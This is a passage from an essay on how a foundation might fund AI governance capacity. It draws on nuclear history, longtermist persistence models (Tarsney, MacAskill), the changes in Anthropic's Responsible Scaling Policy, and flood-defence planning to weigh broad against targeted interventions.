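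The case is good evidence against early blueprints, and some evidence that prepared people can produce a serious plan quickly, since the report appeared within a year of the first atomic explosion. But international control was never achieved, so the case isn't evidence that preparation changes the outcome. Perhaps better advisers, or a better negotiator than Baruch, would have made the difference. Or perhaps no plan would have been acceptable to both governments, in which case more expertise wouldn't have helped.

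These explanations have very different implications for a funder. Suppose there was a 20% chance that some agreement was possible, and that better-prepared people would have raised the chance of reaching it, if it was possible, from 30% to 60%. Preparation would then have raised the overall chance of control by

0.2 × (0.6 − 0.3) = 0.06,

or six percentage points, which would have been worth a great deal of money. If the chance that an agreement was possible was only 1%, the gain would have been 0.3 points. The history doesn't reveal which figure is closer to the truth.

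People can also use these assets badly. Groves had expertise, authority and access to the most powerful people in the country, which is nearly everything Dafoe wants advisers to have. By Dafoe's account, Groves used his position to spread the mistaken belief that the American monopoly on the bomb would last a long time. Few people could contradict him because he controlled the information about nuclear weapons and the world's supplies of nuclear material. Szilard's foresight helped him argue for control of the bomb, but it also led him to hasten its development. In 1939 he helped write the letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that warned President Roosevelt of a possible German bomb and encouraged American work on nuclear chain reactions.

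### The argument from history for broad work

Dafoe's assets relate to AI, but some writers go further and argue that people who care about the distant future should strengthen humanity's general ability to cope with whatever happens. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, imagines a man in 1500 who reads a novel with a telephone in it and decides that he wants future people to communicate over long distances as well as possible. Drawing telephones would make no sense, because he knows almost nothing about how they might work. Beckstead thinks he would do better to help later generations invent the telephone themselves, by becoming a teacher or by fighting political and religious threats to science.

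Beckstead names three conditions for this to be good advice. Future people must want what the man wants, they must be vastly better than he is at getting it, and he must have no very effective way of pursuing it directly. The example comes from a discussion of people who would give up any ordinary good for a tiny chance of an infinitely good outcome. Beckstead suggests that such people could mostly just help humanity survive and flourish, because their descendants would be better at finding such outcomes if any exist.

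The advice therefore applies to AI governance only where the conditions hold. They plausibly hold for a treaty on AI systems that nobody has designed yet. The last condition fails for a test of whether a current model can help somebody make a biological weapon, because people can run that test now. The story also depends on later generations having the chance to solve the problem. A bad attempt to invent the telephone in 1500 could not have prevented people from inventing it later, but a catastrophe could kill the wiser people to whom the present generation hoped to leave the problem.

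Tomasik (2013), in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World*, tells a similar story about an altruist in 1800 who would have known almost nothing of modern economics, biology, psychology or game theory. If he had bet on one specific issue that would matter centuries later, he would almost certainly have chosen wrongly. Tomasik thinks he might have guessed correctly that world peace, philosophical reflection, wisdom and institutions that benefit all sides would matter. The EA Forum entry on broad and narrow interventions quotes a version by the writer Gwern Branwen, in which a man in the England of 1500 tries to prevent the destruction of humanity by spending his life studying the Devil and the Apocalypse, which achieves nothing. He could have made a small but real contribution through work, investment or scientific discovery, because the growth of wealth and science eventually led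 to vaccines and space programmes.

These stories illustrate the difficulty, but they are thought experiments, not records of what altruists achieved. Each compares a targeted project that we now know was useless with a broad one that we now know turned out well. A real altruist in 1800 who wanted peace still had to decide whether to support Napoleon or his enemies. One who wanted to promote wisdom in 1500 might well have paid for more theology. People who choose a broad aim don't have to predict a particular invention, but they still have to judge what would advance that aim.

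The writers disagree even about which broad aims are good. Gwern thinks the man in his example should have helped the economy and science grow, but Tomasik deliberately leaves both off his list. Tomasik worries that faster technology may do more harm than good, and wants ethical and social understanding to advance before technical power. Scientific progress led to both vaccines and nuclear weapons, so whether Gwern's advice was good ultimately depends on whether humanity survives its inventions.

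Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, has made two replies to the argument from history, which the EA Forum entry summarises. One is that comparisons with earlier centuries mislead, because most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since about the middle of the twentieth century. The man of 1500 had no man-made threat of this kind to work on, whereas people today know roughly which technologies to worry about. This seems right, and it makes work on AI a better bet than drawings of telephones. But people can know that a technology is dangerous without knowing which decisions about it will matter. Wells knew that atomic bombs would be dangerous, but he could have known very little about which decisions would matter. Ord's reply therefore supports building up expertise on AI more than making a detailed plan.

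Ord also replies that broad work already receives tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted work. Suppose each doubling of spending on a cause does as much good as the last. The value of an extra dollar is then inversely proportional to current spending. If broad work receives 10,000 times as much money, doubling it would have to do 10,000 times as much good as doubling targeted work for an extra dollar to be equally useful in both. Someone could therefore believe that doubling spending on education and peace would do a thousand times as much good as doubling spending on AI safety, and still give the next dollar to AI safety.

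Real returns may not follow that rule, and the money isn't evenly spread. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney (2023) agree that many broad aims already attract governments and large donors, partly because of their near-term benefits, and that this makes further progress hard for most people. But they consider long-term forecasting and many health systems in developing countries quite neglected. They find it convincing that raising every country's health system to the minimum international standard would save more lives per dollar than handing out bed nets, even counting only the lower risk of extinction from a pandemic.

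Some broad interventions are also in fields where few people work. The testing body's reports could help in many ways, but few people do this kind of work. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* gives a figure of around 1,000 people working on AI alignment and control, the technical problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Ord's point about funding counts heavily against donating to general education in the hope of better AI policy, but it doesn't count against building capacity in a field this small, and may even favour it.

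Muehlhauser raised a more fundamental objection in an early online discussion of Beckstead's ideas. He thought superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than any human, was largely inevitable, and argued that almost all of our effects on the far future must therefore come through our effects on how it develops. Someone had once told him that the ripple effects of a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation were more likely to improve that development than direct work on AI risk was. He found this implausible, though he admitted that people understood ripple effects poorly.

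The objection is only as strong as the belief that superintelligence is coming and will determine what follows. Even if that belief is correct, governance capacity can still affect long-run outcomes, because laws, officials and outside testers can all influence how companies develop a superintelligence. But the objection does imply a deadline, since capacity that arrives after the decisive choices is useless. Suppose those choices are equally likely to fall in any of the next ten years. A body that needs four years to train its staff and earn a reputation has a 40% chance of missing them, and one that needs eight years has an 80% chance. People who expect powerful AI soon should therefore prefer to build capacity that can be used quickly, for example by funding an existing team of testers rather than a new doctoral programme.

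### When capacity serves bad ends

The main weakness of the argument is that capacity helps people do whatever they want, including harmful things. Beckstead recognised this in his 2013 talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*. According to Tomasik's discussion of the slides, Beckstead proposed four broad goals: better coordination between people, greater individual capability, better motives and more access to information. But he warned that broad approaches are more likely to strengthen bad things along with good ones, especially when they increase capability or information. Tomasik accepts coordination and motives as goals. He is less sure about capability and information because they speed up the development of dangers as well as protections, so he asks for "more wisdom" rather than "more intelligence".

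Economic growth is an example of how hard it can be to tell whether the overall effect is good. Greaves and Tarsney discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that faster growth reduces existential risk because humanity would spend less time in the period when its technology is most dangerous. They aren't persuaded. If it matters a great deal who controls the first very advanced AI, and if the values of powerful people tend to improve over time, faster growth could bring that AI sooner, when those values are worse.

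They are more confident about better education, which would produce more informed voters and a stronger supply of scientists, engineers and officials, some of whom would work on managing risks. But some of the scientists and engineers would work on making AI more powerful. Education may still reduce risk overall, if informed voters matter enough or if society is shorter of safety researchers than of builders. The argument has to include a reason like these, because having more skilled people doesn't determine what they will work on.

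Governance capacity faces the same problem. The testing body will train people to find out what AI models can do, and AI companies will want to hire them. Once there, they might make the next model safer or help the company build it sooner. Developers who want to improve a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill as a target. Even a shared perception of the risks, one of Dafoe's assets, can backfire. Generals who learn that advanced AI could threaten their country may support an agreement to limit it or demand that their own side get it first.

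People who try to improve institutional decision-making work with governments, companies and other organizations on things like forecasting, voting methods and the use of evidence. They have debated at length whether to help institutions regardless of their aims. Some offer tools that any institution can use for its own purposes. Others say reformers should choose institutions whose aims are already good, or try to improve the aims themselves. The Effective Institutions Project, which promotes this work, warns in *Improving institutional decision making* that better decisions can be "beneficial for the institution but harmful" to the wider world. A reader of the piece suspected that this harm is easy to miss, because people inside an organization learn fairly soon whether a decision was good for the organization and much later, if at all, whether it was good for anyone else.

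Multiplying the quality of an institution's decisions by a score for its aims gives a rough estimate of the good or harm it does. The score is positive if the institution does good when it gets what it wants, and negative if it does harm. Suppose the testing body publishes a method for measuring what AI models can do, and three institutions use it to make better decisions. The invented figures below show the effect if all three improve by ten points, and if the careless company learns fastest and the regulator slowest.

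| Institution | Score for aims | Effect if all improve equally | Effect if they improve unequally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety regulator | 0.8 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| Careful company | 0.3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 10 = 3 |
| Careless company | −0.5 | −0.5 × 10 = −5 | −0.5 × 15 = −7.5 |
| Total | | 6 | −1.3 |

The same method does good in one case and harm in the other because a different institution uses it most in each. Two of the three institutions have good aims in both cases.

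Defenders of general-purpose tools reply that better decisions should help on average, because most institutions exist to benefit somebody and few set out to do harm. That is plausible, but a few powerful institutions with bad aims could outweigh many harmless ones. Defenders also argue that better decisions lead to better aims, since people who reason well will notice when they are doing damage. Sometimes they will, but a tobacco company can become very good at forecasting and still want to sell cigarettes.

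A stronger reply is that tools spread through professional networks, and reformers can influence who hears of them first. If the early adopters of a forecasting method are mostly well-intentioned, the method may do good even though anyone can copy it. The argument depends on those networks, so it has to be made separately for each tool. It is more convincing for a course that the testing body runs for regulators than for a method it publishes online, which a well-staffed company may be the first to use. Less scrupulous institutions also have more options, which could give them an advantage in competing for influence.

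Improving an institution's aims has its own difficulties. When the Effective Institutions Project consulted people about a definition of the field that included making institutions share the values of effective altruism, most of the 43 who commented disliked that part. Many feared that outsiders would distrust a group trying to align institutions with its own ideology. A testing body with that reputation would lose much of the trust it needs to be useful. Greaves and Tarsney write that huge numbers of talented people have tried for thousands of years to influence human values and institutions, in hundreds of competing directions. They are very uncertain whether anyone can expect to improve either one permanently, and think that any estimate must rest heavily on subjective probabilities.

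### What a capacity argument must still claim

A foundation can make a reasonable case for building capacity without naming the specific official who will use it in 2046. But it does have to say who is likely to use it, for what kind of decision, and why they will probably use it well. It needs the first two to have any reason to think the capacity will matter, and the third to have any reason to think the effect will be good.

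The testing body's likely users might be regulators' technical staff and AI companies' safety teams, who would use its work to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or repair it first. The foundation can leave the model, the year and the danger unspecified, because a body good at finding one sort of flaw will usually have people who can learn to look for another. But the foundation should be wary of claiming that the same staff would be equally useful in a dispute over taxes on data centres, which calls for different skills.

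The reason for expecting people to use the new capacity well needs the most care. A regulator may have a legal duty to protect the public and may expect blame if she ignores a warning. But a company's safety team may want to act on a bad result and lack the power to delay a release. In that case, the foundation could insist that the results also go to somebody outside the company. It could support more than one testing body, so that no single expert gains the kind of monopoly on information that Groves had. It could also prefer assets that are more useful to cautious people than to reckless ones. For example, a method for checking whether a country has kept to a limit on AI training is of little use to a government that wants no limits, but a detailed guide to getting a model to reveal how to make a weapon would help anyone who wants one.

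How confident the foundation must be depends on how much damage bad use would do. Suppose that each good use of an asset brings 100 units of benefit. If each bad use costs 100 units, good uses have to outnumber bad ones for the asset to be worth having. If each bad use costs 300 units, more than three-quarters of the uses have to be good:

0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 300 = 0 units.

This is why a general course on AI policy needs less scrutiny than a laboratory that finds out how models could help someone make a virus.

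Some common capacity arguments fail this test. An applicant might promise to train fifty talented people who will go on to influential careers in AI policy, but those people could end up writing safety rules or lobbying against them. A better application might propose to place engineers in the government offices that write technical rules for AI, where officials currently depend on companies to explain how the models work. The applicants still can't say which rule the engineers will change, but they can identify the users and the decisions. They can also give a reason to expect improvement, since the officials would no longer have to rely on people with a stake in the answer.

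This is a much weaker claim than a full causal model. It gives the trustee a plausible mechanism and some reason to expect good rather than harm, but almost no idea of the size of the effect. She might think that is enough for a modest grant, given how little Muehlhauser's colleagues agreed on which goals were good. A philosopher who doubts that anyone can weigh distant consequences would extend that doubt to trained experts, whose decisions will also have distant consequences. The capacity also has to last until somebody needs it, even though trained staff leave, skills go out of date and governments close agencies.

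## How long the effects of institutions last

Some changes tend to last once made, so a foundation that helps bring one about may not have to trace each later decision that follows from it. Suppose the testing body's early reports lead a legislature to require outside tests before any company releases an advanced model. Nobody can say which models those tests will catch in 2046. But if laws of this kind usually stay in force, and the world is a little safer each year with the law than without it, the benefits accumulate, and the foundation mainly has to trace how its work helps pass the law.

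The extreme case is lock-in, which *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, treats as a stricter form of path dependence. Path dependence means that past decisions have a disproportionate influence on later ones, for example by making one option more expensive. Under lock-in, a past choice effectively makes the alternatives unavailable. Companies that have built their procedures around one testing standard will be reluctant to pay for a better one, which is path dependence. It would be lock-in if no company could realistically switch.

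Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman define a feature of the world as locked in at a certain time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), calls this the best definition he knows. Under this definition, a locked-in feature can keep changing. For example, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, the winner's system of government might change greatly over the centuries, but people could still expect a different long-run future depending on which country had won.

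### The arithmetic of a lasting difference

Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, puts the argument in mathematical form. Longtermism is the view that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions affect the far future, and Tarsney asks whether it is still defensible given how hard the far future is to predict. He considers attempts to move the world into a better state and keep it there, when it would otherwise have stayed out of that state. The value of such an attempt depends on how much better the state is, how much the attempt raises the chance of reaching it, how long it would last, and how long the world would otherwise have gone without it.

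If the legislature would have passed the testing law two years later anyway, the foundation's work makes a difference for only two years, even if the law stays in force for centuries. The difference can end because a later government repeals the law, or because somebody else would have achieved the same thing by then. Tarsney combines both kinds of event into a single rate, *r*.

In the simplest case, *p* is the chance of making the difference, *v* is its value in each year that it lasts, and *r* is the chance in each year that something cancels it. The expected total is

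*p* × *v* × [1 + (1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + …] = *p* × *v* / *r*.

Suppose the foundation has a 10% chance of securing the law, and the law is worth 100 units a year. If *r* is 1%, the expected total is 0.1 × 100 / 0.01 = 1,000 units. If *r* is 0.1%, the expected total is 10,000 units.

| Chance of cancellation each year | Still in effect after 20 years | Still in effect after 100 years | Expected total |
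|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 10,000 units |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 1,000 units |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% | 200 units |
| 10% | 12% | less than 0.01% | 100 units |

Most of the tenfold gain from cutting *r* from 1% to 0.1% arrives very late. Over the first century, the cut raises the expected total only from about 630 units to about 950. A funder who cares mainly about the next hundred years therefore has much less reason to look for extreme persistence than one who counts every later century equally.

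The sum also implies that neglected work can have more lasting effects than well-protected work. Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that a government repeals the testing law, and an 8% chance each year that somebody else would have secured it. Together they give an *r* of about 10% and a total of 100 units. Making repeal impossible would raise the total only to 125. If the foundation instead found an equally useful law with the same chance of repeal, but only a 1% chance each year that somebody else would secure it, the total would be about 333.

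Uncertainty about *r* raises the expected total. If the foundation thinks *r* is equally likely to be 5% or 0.1%, the expected total is the average of 200 and 10,000 units, or 5,100. The average rate of 2.55% would give only about 390. But almost all of the 5,100 units come from the 0.1% case, so the foundation needs a reason to give that case a 50% chance instead of 1%.

### Tarsney's fuller versions

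Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. The first is to fund public health programmes in poor countries, which would yield about 10,000 quality-adjusted life years (one is a year lived in good health). He derives this figure from estimates by the charity evaluator GiveWell. The second is to reduce the risk of human extinction, for example through research on pandemics. For this option, he counts only the benefits that arrive more than a thousand years from now, and mostly chooses figures unfavourable to it.

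He assumes that if all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, it could raise its chance of surviving that long by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of the total, so *p* is two trillionths of one percentage point, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

In his "steady state" version, people never settle other stars. They produce 6 billion life years of value annually, about as much as he thinks they do today, for at most another 500 million years. Unless *r* is extremely small, the simple formula still holds, and the expected total is roughly

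2 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 6 × 10⁹ / *r* = 0.00012 / *r* life years.

This exceeds the 10,000 life years from public health only if *r* is below about 0.000000012 a year, or one cancelling event in 83 million years. Tarsney thinks this condition is very demanding, since another intelligent species might well evolve sooner and take humanity's place. But the result is sensitive to his cautious figures. If $1 million lowers the risk by one in ten billion, and future people produce a hundred times as much value each year, *r* only has to be below about 0.006 a year.

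In his "cubic growth" version, people start to settle other stars in about a thousand years and spread in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light. Each star supports 300 million people on average. The number of stars within reach grows with the cube of time, *t*, so the total depends roughly on

∫ *t*³ e^(−*rt*) d*t* = 6 / *r*⁴.

A tenfold cut in *r* can therefore multiply the total by 10,000, because the difference lasts ten times as long and can affect a thousand times as many stars by the end. Reducing the risk of extinction does about three times as much good as public health at an *r* of 0.0001, and about 33,000 times as much at 0.00001. The two are equal when *r* is about 0.000135, or one cancelling event in 7,400 years.

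Tarsney then accounts for uncertainty about which version is right. Even if there is only a one in a thousand chance that people will settle the stars and, if they do, a one in a thousand chance that *r* is one in a million or less, the long-run project still does at least 47 times as much good. He concludes that longtermism withstands this challenge for anyone who maximises expected value. But the advantage could depend on assumptions with a joint probability of 10⁻¹⁸ or lower, and he thinks it is reasonable to be uneasy about basing a decision on such small probabilities. He also suspects that longtermists should think in thousands or millions of years rather than billions.

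Tarsney is less hopeful about institutions. Reforms are relatively easy to undo, and if one fails today, people can often achieve it later, so *r* is probably much higher for them than for human survival. The thousand-year starting point makes this a severe problem. At a loss of 1% a year, the chance that a reform still makes a difference after a thousand years is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. His larger estimates apply to a governance project only if it prevents extinction or brings about something much more durable than an ordinary law.

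### How long institutions have lasted

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions written since 1789 and estimated that half last no longer than about 19 years, even though constitutions are usually harder to change than ordinary laws. If the risk of replacement were the same every year, *r* would be about 3.6%, and fewer than 3% of constitutions would last 100 years. They found that constitutions tend to last longer when their drafters involve many groups, go into detail and allow for amendment. A new constitution may copy much of the old one, so the rate overstates how quickly the contents disappear. Even so, the estimate is a reason to be cautious about expecting a testing law to matter in 2126.

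The size of a change is a poor guide to how long its effects last. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) uses research on the bombing of Japan and Vietnam to support his doubt that many actions have large, lasting effects. About half a century after the bombing, economists found no statistically significant differences in population, poverty or consumption between the most and least heavily bombed areas. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had returned to their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. The comparison with governance is loose, because people can rebuild a city on a site that still has a good harbour, but they may not rebuild an agency.

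Other researchers have found effects that seem to outlive their causes by generations. The economist Nathan Nunn found that the African countries that had lost the most people to slave traders, relative to their size, were poorer in 2000. He and Leonard Wantchekon later found that members of the ethnic groups that had suffered most trusted other people less. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026), a position paper on which values AI should have, offers an explanation for such results, which is that institutions and values support each other, so values can persist and keep influencing institutions long after the event that produced them.

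Morgan Kelly, another economist, argued in 2019 that the results of many studies of this kind are less certain than reported. Neighbouring places resemble each other in climate, trade, religion and much else, so fifty countries provide far fewer than fifty independent pieces of evidence. Kelly re-examined more than two dozen published studies. In many of them, artificial random data in which neighbouring places had similar values predicted modern outcomes about as well as the historical cause did.

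His criticism weakens the evidence but doesn't show that history had no effect. Researchers can reply with tests that a result would probably fail if it arose only because neighbouring places are alike. For example, Nunn and Wantchekon looked at parts of the world that the Atlantic and Indian Ocean slave trades hadn't reached, and found no tendency for people further from the coast to be more trusting. This makes a general effect of geography less likely, though it can't rule out every other difference between African regions. Thorstad adds that studies have identified only a few dozen of these lasting effects, and that most of the events behind them also mattered greatly at the time. Few of those events resemble a modest grant whose main effects come centuries later.

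Famous survivors give an even more misleading impression. People who believe in the power of institutions often mention Roman law, parts of which influence European courts today, but seldom the legal codes that nobody uses, because few people have heard of them. If a thousand institutions each faced a 1% chance of ending every year, about seven would be left after five centuries. A historian who studied only those seven might conclude that good design makes institutions last, when the seven had faced the same risk as the rest and been lucky. Even Roman law had fallen largely out of use in much of western Europe before medieval scholars revived it, and its drafters could hardly have planned that revival.

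Lasting effects can also be bad. The harm from the slave trade may have lasted for centuries, and historians can agree that Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the world while disagreeing about whether the change was for the better. In the formula, a small *r* magnifies *v* whether *v* is positive or negative.

### What lasted of Anthropic's policy

AI governance is too new for anyone to measure whether its effects last for decades, but one of its best-known commitments has already ended. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached certain dangerous capabilities, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording,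 under which this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment after about two years and five months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that overall risk depends on every leading developer. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast.

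In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund describe what changed in the policy and show that some parts lasted much longer than others.

| Part of the policy | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Pausing if safeguards fall behind | Dropped |
| Security against theft by the most capable states | Now a recommendation to the whole industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Kept, whatever competitors do |
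| An officer responsible for compliance, and a channel for reporting violations | Kept |
| Publishing an account of risks | Expanded, with a report every three to six months |

The commitment to pause was weaker than many people had believed. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, and the second version widened this exception to cover competitors who passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, which gives outsiders much less to rely on than a promise to pause.

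The policy's wider effects may outlast the promise. Eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Anthropic (2026) presents this as a success of its original theory that its example would encourage competitors and eventually inform laws. It acknowledges that another part of the theory failed. The company had hoped that dangerous capabilities would lead to agreement that action was needed, but its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and governments acted slowly.

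It is hard to say how much of the success is due to Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted their frameworks within months. They may have been following Anthropic's example, or they may have been about to write something similar anyway. In Tarsney's terms, the second possibility means a high *r*, because others would soon have made the same difference. Some parts of the policy also spread more than others. The laws that Anthropic lists require companies to write and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, which costs much less than stopping work on a profitable model.

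This suggests a flaw in using a constant *r* for governance. A promise to pause costs nothing while no pause is needed, and becomes expensive at exactly the moment when it would be useful. Suppose a promise has a 5% chance of being dropped in each of five quiet years, and only a 30% chance of holding in the year when keeping it would hurt. The chance that it does its job is

0.95⁵ × 0.3 ≈ 0.23,

whereas a funder who applied the quiet-year rate to all six years would have expected 74%. One reversal can't reveal the true figures, and people noticed this one because it was a reversal. But anyone who wants a commitment to last should ask what keeping it would cost in the year that matters, and who could insist on it.

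The testing body has reason to prefer access that companies can't withdraw by rewriting their own policies. The foundation also has a more specific reason to fund the body. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic limited outside review of its risk reports partly because it saw no well-established organizations able to do the work on a larger scale. A competent testing body would weaken that excuse for Anthropic and its competitors. But Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic's policy requires such a review only for very capable models whose reports contain significant redactions.

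### Why AI could make early choices last

The historical evidence suggests that most effects fade, but MacAskill argues that this may soon change. People have struggled to control the future because they die, can't choose their successors' values and can't build institutions that reliably carry out their wishes after their death. New inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals have also disrupted the institutions they did build. He thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's, could remove many of these causes of change.

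MacAskill's main example is a constitution that an AGI enforces. Suppose one country or alliance came to dominate the world after AGI arrived. Its leaders could train an AGI to understand their constitution and give it the goal of enforcing it. They could then design police and military robots to obey the constitution, and keep copies of the AGI in several places in case one was destroyed. If they feared that later versions had drifted, they could reload the original and ask it to check. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American Constitution.

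Institutions could also have lasting effects without a world government. Rulers who no longer aged could stay in power indefinitely. Two countries could build an AGI to enforce a treaty between them, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, adds that a single country might use AI to make threats or promises that it couldn't later take back. If star systems turned out to be much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settled one first might keep it.

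Lock-in can begin before any of this technology exists. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure power for ten years, use that time to secure another twenty, and then forty. A temporary advantage can become permanent in this way if *r*, the chance of losing power in each period, falls quickly enough. If *r* stays at 10%, the chance of keeping power for ten periods is about 35%, and it keeps falling towards zero over more periods. If *r* halves each period, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of holding power forever is about 81%.

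MacAskill isn't confident that any of these events will occur. He expects developments this century to remove about a third of the variance in how valuable the future could be, mostly through routes other than extinction or AI takeover. He also doubts that extinction is as special as Tarsney's comparison suggests. He thinks it more likely than not that if humans died out, another species on Earth would eventually build a civilization, and he puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50%, there would be a 25% chance that the region stayed empty, so preventing extinction would be worth about 75% less than it first appears, provided the replacements were as good as we are.

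If he is right, the testing law only has to survive until the decisive choices are made and influence them in a way that persists. With a 5% chance of being lost each year, it would have a 36% chance of still being in force after twenty years. This condition is much easier to meet than surviving for a thousand years, and it is the best reason to think that ordinary governance work could have very long effects. But it depends on AGI arriving within that time and on somebody using it to entrench an outcome. A bad rule could also become permanent as easily as a good one, which is one reason to prefer work that keeps options open.

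Many people who accept that early choices may last still doubt that anyone can steer their long-run effects. Societies, technologies and moral beliefs influence each other in ways that nobody can model over centuries, and the same reform might help in one future and do harm in another. On this view, people understand the main threats to survival well enough to reduce them, but "a better future" covers an unlimited range of possibilities, and no single action would bring it about. Few people have also set out to improve the distant future and succeeded. The people who abolished slavery or won votes for women achieved changes that have lasted for generations, but they were fighting for people alive at the time.

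MacAskill's argument doesn't fully answer this. Tarsney distinguishes between lacking the power to make a lasting difference and lacking the knowledge to choose a good one, and AGI-enforced institutions would mainly supply the power. MacAskill does have a reply to those who make an exception for AI takeover. AI systems that took control would probably build a civilization of their own, so anyone who wants to prevent a takeover for the sake of the distant future must believe that human civilization would be better. They can't then claim that comparing long-run futures is hopeless.

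That reply works best for stark comparisons, such as between a world dictatorship and a world with many centres of power. It helps much less with the details of a testing law, where the foundation must again estimate a narrow margin between the chance of helping and the chance of doing harm. A rule that lasts ten times as long has ten times the expected value, but that margin is no easier to estimate.

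## Choosing plans that hold up across many futures

Engineers choose the height of a flood wall without knowing how far the sea will rise, and foresters plant trees that someone else will cut down. Planners like these have developed ways to decide without a full forecast, which a foundation unsure about 2046 might use.

### Plans in stages

*A practical guide to long-term planning*, a 2021 EA Forum post by an adviser to UK officials, describes a pattern the adviser found in almost every long-term plan. These plans move from a vision, often without a date, to broad targets 10 to 30 years ahead, then to more detailed targets a few years ahead, and finally to the steps people take now.

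UK climate policy follows this pattern. The Climate Change Act 2008 originally required an 80% cut in emissions by 2050, and Parliament raised this to net zero in 2019. The Climate Change Committee, an official advisory body, recommends carbon budgets 5 to 15 years ahead, each capping the country's emissions over five years. The government then chooses policies to stay within them, so nobody in 2008 had to know what cars or boilers people would buy in 2045.

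A plan for the testing body might look like this.

| Stage | Aim |
|---|---|
| Vision | No AI model causes a catastrophe |
| By 2040 | Every government that hosts a leading AI company can get tests it trusts |
| By 2029 | Four companies give access before release, and two regulators use the reports |
| This year | Hire testers and publish a first method |

Emissions cause warming, and officials can measure them in tonnes, so they know that meeting a carbon budget brings the climate plan's 2050 target closer. This plan lacks that advantage because AI risk has no such unit. Four access agreements are useful only if they lead to tests that somebody acts on, and the theory of change depended on the same assumption. The adviser recommends staged planning to longtermists who lack intermediate goals and suggests that it "shouldn't be too difficult", but Muehlhauser's hundreds of hours of discussion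 are evidence that it is difficult.

The adviser also reports, citing the book *The Good Ancestor*, that very few businesses or government organizations set targets more than about 30 years ahead. Climate projections to 2100 influence governments' concerns, but governments' targets stop much sooner. The adviser takes this as evidence that the best most planners can do is be in a good position in about 30 years and leave their successors able to deal with what comes next.

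The 30-year limit is weak evidence for that conclusion, because planners may have other reasons to stop there. Ministers face elections, and the usual cost-benefit analysis gives distant effects little weight. The UK government discounts benefits by 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and by somewhat less after that, so a benefit of 100 units counts as 36 in 30 years' time and about 5 in 100 years' time. About one percentage point of the 3.5% accounts for the risk that a catastrophe wipes out the benefit. The rest reflects economic growth and a preference for having things sooner, and longtermists would mostly leave both out when considering extinction. At a constant 1%, the same benefits would count as 74 and 37.

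The adviser gives better support for the conclusion by pointing out that nobody can write a plan for a billion years that differs from one for a thousand. People who care about the very distant future still have to act within the period they can influence. For AI, the useful period may be much shorter than 30 years. The UK's 2021 review of foreign and defence policy looked only nine years ahead, which the adviser considered reasonable given how fast technology and international relations change.

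For the testing body, leaving successors well placed might mean recording which methods failed, training people in more than one organization and avoiding contracts that nobody can end. This is the argument from capacity applied to a specific date, and it has the same weakness, since the successors may not want what the foundation wants.

### Plans that change on purpose

In an adaptive plan, people decide in advance what to monitor and what would make them change course. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, has had such a plan for the tidal Thames since 2012. According to the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021), the plan assumes that the sea will rise by 90 centimetres by 2100 but can accommodate up to 2.7 metres. Staff monitor ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the flood defences, how many people live nearby, and how often the steel gates of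 the Thames Barrier close to protect London from the tide. The agency might bring a project forward if sea level changes, or choose a different one if the number of people at risk changes.

The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* sets out a schedule in which staff review the indicators every five years and update the whole plan every ten. Their 2016 review found that the sea had risen by about 4.5 millimetres a year between 1999 and 2014, slightly faster than projected, but they did not change the plan's dates. They had no data on waves and couldn't accurately measure the habitat between high and low tide. They found no trend in Barrier closures, even though the Barrier had closed unusually often in the winter of 2013 to 2014.

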